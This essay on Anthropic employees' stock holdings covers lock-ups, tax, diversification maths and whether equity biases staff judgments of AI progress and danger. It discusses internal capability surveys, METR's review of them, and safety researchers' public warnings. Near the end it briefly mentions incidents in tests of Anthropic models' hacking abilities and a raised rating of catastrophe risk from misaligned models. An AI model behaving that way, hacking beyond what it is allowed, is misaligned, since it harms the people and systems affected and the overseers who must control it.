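Lock-ups explain most of what Anthropic's employees held in the weeks after the listing. Employees could sell at most 10% of their $232 billion in shares, so they had to keep about $209 billion whether or not they wanted to. Only their choices about the other $23 billion could show whether they preferred to hold the stock, and nobody has published how much of it they sold.

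The sale in early 2026 gave employees more choice, but companies usually exclude recent hires from tender offers and cap how much each person may sell. An employee who sold the maximum might still have had most of her wealth in Anthropic. Others may have kept their shares because they expected a listing soon and preferred to sell then, which did not require unusual optimism about the price.

Some employees have a tax reason to delay selling, depending on the kind of equity they have. An employee owes income tax on a restricted stock unit when she receives the share, whether or not she sells it. Selling the share immediately adds almost no tax, so tax is a poor reason to keep it.

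An employee who has recently exercised options may do better by waiting to sell. Holding the shares long enough, usually at least a year, can cut the top federal tax rate on her gain from 37% to 20%. She would then keep 80 cents of each dollar instead of 63 on a share that cost her almost nothing. Under the cost formula from the first section, with a volatility of 50% and risk aversion of 2, that saving justifies a wait of up to about 13 months, even for someone with all her wealth in the stock. Waiting longer after she qualifies for the lower rate saves little more.

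Personal holdings also overstate how much stock people plan to keep, because some of it is pledged to charity. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion. The Amodeis' sales of $280 million were about 7% of that amount. Some employees have made pledges too, and Anthropic has matched some of their stock donations.

A donor might hold pledged shares in the hope of giving more later. The risk in one donor's shares hardly matters to a charity with many other sources of money. But if several Anthropic employees provide most of a small field's income, a fall in Anthropic's stock would cut all of those donations at once. They could avoid this by giving the shares early and letting charities sell them, which also normally avoids tax on the gain.

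Private information could be a better reason to hold shares in an AI company than in most others. Employees may see a new model's abilities, or a jump in customers' use, months before the public does. Those who chose not to sell at a $350 billion valuation soon saw investors value the company at $900 billion. However, the valuation had already risen sixfold in the year before that sale, so employees who simply expected the rise to continue would also have kept their shares.

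Testing whether employees' decisions to sell reflect private information requires data on many sales at many companies, including sales followed by a fall in the share price. Two successful AI companies can't provide that. Now that Anthropic is listed, the ban on insider trading may also prevent an employee with valuable inside information from selling her shares, whether the news is good or bad.

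### Why a later rise doesn't show that holding was prudent

An employee who sold Anthropic shares at $97 on the first day, 19 November, looked shrewd on 24 November, when they closed at $81.91, and foolish on 3 December, when they closed at $121.04. Those later prices didn't affect the quality of her decision, which depended on what she knew when she sold.

Suppose an employee has $10 million, all in employer stock, with a 40% chance of quadrupling and a 60% chance of losing nine tenths of its value. On average she would end up with $16.6 million, so the stock is a bargain for a diversified investor. But if her relative risk aversion is 2, keeping all of it is worth only as much to her as about $1.6 million in guaranteed cash, so she should sell most of it.

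If 1,000 people at unrelated companies held such a stock, about 400 would end up with $40 million each and could cite the price as proof that they had been right. The other 600 would have $1 million each and attract much less attention. Anthropic and OpenAI are well known because they succeeded, so their employees' experience is a biased guide to what employees at AI startups should have expected.

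Whether an employee was right to hold her shares depends on what she could reasonably expect at the time and how much of her wealth she was risking. A single rise in the price of such a volatile stock is only weak evidence that she had good information.

### What the average holding is worth

Take an employee with the average $44 million in Anthropic stock and no other wealth, who holds it all for one year. Assume a volatility of 50% for the stock and 18% for the market. The difference between the squared volatilities is 0.25 − 0.0324 = 0.2176. With risk aversion of 2 and a period of one year, the formula gives

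$44 million × exp(−0.2176) = $35.4 million

The risk she bears is as bad for her as giving up $8.6 million. The table shows how this amount changes as she sells stock and puts the proceeds in a market fund. It ignores tax and assumes she keeps the same proportion in the stock for the whole year. The 90% row assumes she sells everything the staged rules allow at the listing, and the 55% row assumes she does so again after the earnings report.

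| Share of wealth in Anthropic | Worth of her $44 million | Return above the market that would justify the share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $35.4 million | 44 points |
| 90% | $36.9 million | 39 points |
| 55% | $41.2 million | 24 points |
| 10% | $43.9 million | 4 points |

Selling the first $4.4 million is worth about $1.5 million to her. The last column also shows how good her information would have to be to justify keeping the stock. An advantage of 4.5 percentage points a year, as in the ESPP results, would justify holding only about a tenth of her wealth in Anthropic.

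The assumed volatility may be too low. Closing prices in the first two weeks had an annualized volatility above 100%. Two weeks is a very short sample, and new listings often become less volatile, but if that volatility lasted a year, her $44 million would be worth less than $17 million to her.

### Why the average misleads

Few employees have close to $44 million. Fore cites a CNBC estimate that at least 400 early hires have $100 million or more. If those 400 average $250 million, they own $100 billion together, and the other 4,900 employees average about $27 million. Among those 4,900, someone who joined in 2022 may have far more than someone who joined in October 2026 and hasn't yet earned any shares.

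By the formula, an employee with $2 million and no other wealth also loses about a fifth. An early hire who sold in both earlier buybacks may have millions in other investments, which would make her loss smaller. A new hire's main asset is usually future pay, much of which also depends on Anthropic.

The formula also assumes that people feel a given percentage loss equally at every level of wealth, which is less plausible when someone is very wealthy. An employee with $44 million could lose half of it and live much as before, but losing a third would change the life of an employee with $3 million who needs $2 million for a house and retirement. If the stock's expected return is 8%, the richer employee has only about a 0.2% chance of falling below $10 million within the year, while the other has about a 24% chance of falling below the $2 million she needs.

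The richer employee benefits most from selling the first few million dollars, because that secures her standard of living. She may then care little about the risk in the rest, especially if she plans to give it away. With risk aversion of 0.5, holding the whole $44 million for a year costs her about $2.3 million, and with no risk aversion it costs nothing. Even with no risk aversion, she gains by holding Anthropic stock instead of the market only if she expects it to do better.

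AI company employees may have an unusual reason to keep some of their stock. At most companies, job losses and falls in the share price come together. But if AI becomes able to do AI research, an Anthropic researcher could lose her job in the same year that the shares rise sharply. Gains on the stock would then replace part of her lost salary. A fund that holds many AI companies would also provide this protection, and would still do so if a competitor automated AI research first.

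## How AI company staff judge their own company's progress and risks

Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic own so much stock in their company that almost any opinion about it is also an opinion about their own wealth. Whether this distorts their judgment may depend on what they are judging, and an employee can be right about one question and wrong about another. The questions include how well the company will do commercially, how fast AI is improving, how dangerous AI is in general, and whether the company adds to that danger or reduces it.

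### Predictions from other companies

The evidence from other companies suggests four predictions about AI company staff.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | Staff grow more confident after a rise in the valuation or a run of fast progress | Their forecasts rise no more than later results justify |
| Loyalty | Staff rate their own company's safety above rivals' by a wider margin than outsiders do | Outsiders see the same gap |
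| Sorting | People who join and stay already thought better of the company than those who declined an offer or left | Both groups gave the same ratings before they chose |
| Private information | Staff forecasts are more accurate than those of well-informed outsiders | Outsiders do as well or better |

The table omits inertia because it affects what employees hold, not what they believe. Several of the predictions could be true at once. Google's traders, for instance, were too optimistic about deadlines but could still tell when a project was in trouble.

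### Commercial success

Very little evidence exists about how AI company staff expect their shares to perform. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a survey on it, and employees' holdings are a poor measure of their expectations because lock-ups and sale limits largely determine them. Anthropic's employees may sell more shares after the company reports its annual earnings. If they expect past price changes to continue, they should keep more of those shares after a price rise than after a fall.

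Departures will be hard to interpret too, because an employee with $40 million can retire while fully expecting the company to thrive. The study of LinkedIn CVs found that heavy departures are a mild warning about future returns at most companies. On the day Anthropic listed, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* what the new wealth would mean for the company's ability to keep its staff.

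### How much AI speeds up their work

We know more about how well technical workers judge AI's effect on their own productivity, though the best test comes from outside the AI companies. From February to June 2025, the research nonprofit METR (2026) had 16 experienced open-source developers work on real tasks from their own projects, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took about 20% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

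If a ten-hour task took twelve hours with AI, the typical developer thought AI had cut it to eight. These developers worked on open-source projects, so working for an AI company doesn't explain their error. If AI company staff overestimate how much AI helps them, they may just be making the same mistake as these developers.

AI tools have improved greatly since then. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, but many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The experiment therefore probably missed the people who benefit most, and METR considers its results unreliable. The refusals show how highly developers value the tools, but the developers in the first experiment also thought the tools were helping.

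METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about how AI affected their speed and the value of what they produced. The median worker reported being three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. One likely reason is that people use AI for minor tasks they would once have skipped. Anthropic found that 8.6% of the tasks its staff gave to its coding tool were fixes for small annoyances of this kind.

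The survey gives little evidence that workers extrapolate from past growth. The median worker estimated a gain in value of 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026. Another year of the same proportional growth would take it to about 3.1 times, but the median forecast was 2.5. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier overestimates. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and the survey wasn't designed to represent AI companies. METR would like to see it repeated inside those companies.

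### Anthropic's fourfold estimate

Anthropic has asked its staff a similar question. Technical staff put their productivity gain from AI at about four times on average, according to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, questions what this figure means. On a straightforward reading, Anthropic would be just as happy to lose AI altogether if each technical employee could do four hours' work in one hour.

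That is probably too high as a measure of value. If staff were thinking about speed, and speed overstates value by as much as in METR's survey, the gain in value would be about 1.9 to 2.7 times. OpenAI's researchers answered a different question, and their answer implies a smaller gain. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep its coding agents. If 60% of the team with agents is as good as the whole team without them, the agents multiply each person's contribution by about 1.7.

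Anthropic's main conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figure. The company estimated that doubling the pace of AI progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than staff reported, or about fortyfold. Suppose that progress is proportional to productivity raised to a fixed power e. If 40^e = 2, then e is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain in productivity speeds up progress by

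4^0.19 ≈ 1.3 times

If the true gain in productivity is only twofold, progress is about 1.14 times as fast. Staff could therefore be wrong by a factor of two without changing the conclusion that progress had not doubled. An error in e, which Anthropic estimated itself, would matter more.

Staff also overestimated some specific results. In the first weeks of internal use, several claimed that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic followed up, each contribution turned out to be real but smaller or different than it first seemed. In some cases, a person had specified the approach and the model had carried it out. But Anthropic's follow-up concentrated on positive claims, and the most impressive early reports tend to prove less impressive when checked, even if staff are right on average.

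### Whether a model could replace a junior researcher

Anthropic also asks staff whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher, partly to decide whether stricter safety measures are needed. Optimism about the company could push employees toward yes if they want to believe in the model's abilities, or toward no if they want to believe that the company is safe.

Sixteen employees answered this question about Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026. Five didn't choose the lowest answer, a less than 50% chance that the model would qualify within three months. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the sixteen thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never answered the question directly.

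Anthropic used the survey as its main evidence that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found this evidence inadequate. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening that it would help decide whether the stricter safety level applied, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. Because the lowest answer option covered 0% to 50%, the survey couldn't have shown that the chance was very low even if everyone had chosen that option.

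The first round of answers was less reassuring than the final result. If the five employees meant a probability of at least 50%, the average estimate was at least about 16%, even if the other eleven gave a probability of 0%.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, partly because after months of public use no one had credibly reported that the model had automated a risky field of research. The five employees had therefore probably overrated the model or, as Anthropic believed, mostly misread the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressured them strongly, although it received only summaries of the follow-ups. But if a company questions only the alarming answers, its survey will tend to look reassuring even if the danger is real.

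Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview and didn't follow up with them. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to within three months, so the average estimate for that period was at least 17%. Anthropic suspected that people would have lowered their estimates after a conversation. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, judged that the model wasn't close to replacing its researchers, and Anthropic relied mainly on that judgment and on daily experience with the model.

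### What OpenAI's agents completed

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures what coding agents do as well as what researchers think of them. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI estimated that in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

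These figures may reflect changes in which tasks researchers assigned, as well as improvements in the agents. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If a team gave its agents only these two kinds of task, increasing the share of monitoring tasks from a quarter to half would raise the overall success rate from 39% to 52%, even if the agents didn't improve.

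The same differences could explain why colleagues disagree. A researcher who mostly uses agents to monitor training runs will think much better of them than one who uses them to write serving code. Neither needs to be biased by equity or loyalty, and a survey of 16 or 18 people could easily include too many of either.

### Forecasts by company staff and other experts

In studies that compare them, the forecasts of AI company staff differ little from those of other experts. If the staff have useful private information, their forecasts should at least differ. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 27 AI company staff, 25 AI policy specialists, 69 economists, 38 forecasters with very accurate records, and 401 members of the public. Most expected AI to advance substantially by 2030, and every group rated a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses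 people at most tasks, the least likely of three.

Forecasts varied much more within the groups than between them. The median forecast for US economic growth up to 2030 was about 2.5% a year in every group. The gap was larger in forecasts to 2050 that assumed rapid AI progress, with economists expecting growth of 3.5% a year and AI experts 5.3%. But the 5.3% figure combines company staff with policy specialists, whose employers have no stock.

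With only 27 company staff, the study could miss a moderate difference. If individual estimates of the chance of rapid progress have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the comparison with economists has a margin of error of about seven points. The staff who took part may also be unusual. Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour. Someone with millions of dollars of AI stock has little reason to accept that offer, so the people whose stock would most affect their judgment may have been the least likely to respond.

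Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) similarly reports no systematic differences between the industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy professionals on its panel. Company leaders, however, seem to differ from these experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's full report, found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

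Progress has been much faster than the panel expected on at least one question. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous unsolved problems in mathematics. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis did this in November 2026. Spreading the 60% evenly over fifteen years would give only about a 4% chance in the first year.

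This supports the leaders' general view that AI would progress quickly, but it comes from one question about one field. It also doesn't show that ordinary employees had private information, since industry professionals on the panel made very similar forecasts to everyone else's.

### Public warnings and resignations

Several AI company staff have emphasized the dangers of AI, which suggests that owning stock does not simply make people optimistic. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned publicly. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives".

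Several of Coxon's former colleagues supported him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger also wrote that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned. A third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", Fortune (2026) reported a day later.

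Senior staff at OpenAI have also issued warnings. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described growing dangers and called for mandatory safety rules and for companies to slow down voluntarily. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when needed.

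These statements show that people with a large stake in AI can see its dangers, but they don't show what the average employee thinks. The Anthropic staff who spoke up work on safety, so they may have worried about AI long before they had any stock. Marks's remark about seniority is an impression, but if it is correct, the most concerned staff probably include many of those with the most stock. Senior employees may be more worried because they know more, because people who feared AI joined the company early, or because they feel freer to speak.

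A resignation is better evidence that an employee is sincere than that the employee is right. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon gave up his equity to leave, which suggests he meant what he said, but people can make large sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. Two public resignations are also weak evidence of what the thousands who stayed believe. Some of them may agree with those who left but have decided they can do more good from inside.

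### Fear of AI and trust in an employer

An employee can be frightened of AI and still think too well of her own company. Suppose two researchers both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. One thinks it would rise to 13% if her company shut down, because less careful rivals would take the lead. The other thinks it would fall to 8%, because the race would slow down. Both would give the same answer to a survey question about the chance of catastrophe, though only the first thinks her employer makes the world safer.

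Hubinger's estimate therefore can't show whether he judges Anthropic too favorably. He praised the company's effort, saying that it was "trying its best", but a company can try its best and still increase the danger. He also criticized it, saying that it was not clearly on track to solve the problem, but that leaves open whether he thinks the world would be safer without Anthropic.

Equity also gives staff less reason to deny the danger of AI in general than one might expect. If AI becomes extremely powerful, it may be both very dangerous and very profitable. Anthropic went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion two months after its researchers warned that AI might kill everyone. But a decision that Anthropic in particular should stop would hurt the shares. If equity distorts employees' judgment, it should most affect their view of their own company's part in the danger, which public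 estimates of extinction risk don't measure.

Self-selection could produce the same combination without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 1,000 researchers all put the risk from AI at 15%, and half of them think a safety-focused company reduces it. If only that half apply to work there, its employees will be very worried about AI and very favorable to their employer from the first day, though they could still be wrong about the employer.

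Coxon and Robinson show that some staff judge their own company harshly, at least by the time they leave. Coxon's account is especially useful because he worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and says he is leaving the industry. He thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were locked in a race. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he said both companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. His more favorable view of Anthropic's staff may reflect what he saw, but it may also reflect his earlier choice to leave OpenAI for Anthropic.

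In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in tests of its models' hacking abilities. The change shows that Anthropic is willing to judge itself less favorably. But it came after the incidents, so it isn't evidence that staff had judged the risk correctly beforehand.

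The idea that staff fear AI but trust their employer too much is plausible but almost untested. There seems to be no published survey in which staff at several AI companies rate the safety of both their own company and its rivals.

### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

There also appears to be no study that directly tests whether equity changes how AI company staff judge progress or danger. Its effect is hard to isolate because staff with more equity tend to differ in other ways that could affect their judgment. An engineer who joined Anthropic in 2022 probably has far more stock than a recent recruit, but she has also had longer to become attached to the company, has repeatedly chosen to stay, and knows more about how it works. If she rates its safety highly, any of these could be the reason.

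A survey could begin by measuring whether staff favor their own company at all. Suppose researchers ask employees of Anthropic and OpenAI to rate both companies' safety out of ten. Write AA for the average rating that Anthropic's staff give Anthropic and AO for the rating they give OpenAI. OO and OA are the ratings that OpenAI's staff give OpenAI and Anthropic. The average favoritism is

½ × [(AA − AO) + (OO − OA)]

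If Anthropic's staff rate their own company 8 and OpenAI 4, while OpenAI's staff rate their own company 6 and Anthropic 7, the result is ½ × (4 − 1) = 1.5 points. Any difference between the companies that both groups see cancels out. In this example, both groups rate Anthropic as safer, but they favor their own employer by an average of 1.5 points.

Researchers could separate selection from what happens after people join by surveying everyone who receives a job offer, before they decide whether to accept. If those who accept are already 1.5 points more favorable than those who decline, selection could explain the whole gap. If the gap appears only later, researchers would have to look at equity, identification with the company or knowledge gained on the job. They would also need to keep surveying people who leave, as with the chemical plant.

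The effect of equity is harder to isolate, but one way is to compare employees who joined just before and just after a funding round. Suppose a company promises each recruit $500,000 of shares at its latest valuation, and a new round then triples the share price. Someone who joined a month before the round has three times as many shares as someone who joined a month after it, but the two should have had similar reasons for joining, experience of the company and access to information. If the earlier recruits rate the company as safer, their larger stake is the most likely reason, although gratitude for the sudden gain could also play a part.

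The effect could easily be too small to find at one company. Reliably detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation takes about 400 people in each group, and few companies hire that many in a month. Researchers would probably have to combine data from several funding rounds and companies. They would also have to check that recruits hadn't hurried to join because they knew a round was coming.

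To test whether staff have useful inside knowledge, OpenAI could ask staff and outside experts to forecast how many of a fixed set of research tasks its agents will complete in six months' time. If the staff forecasts are more accurate, staff know something useful, even if their forecasts are too high on average. OpenAI could run a similar test for danger by asking staff to forecast how many serious safety incidents outside investigators will confirm at their own company and at a rival over the next year. Unlike forecasts of extinction, these can be scored. If staff underestimate the number at their own company but not at the rival, they are judging their employer too kindly, however much they fear AI.
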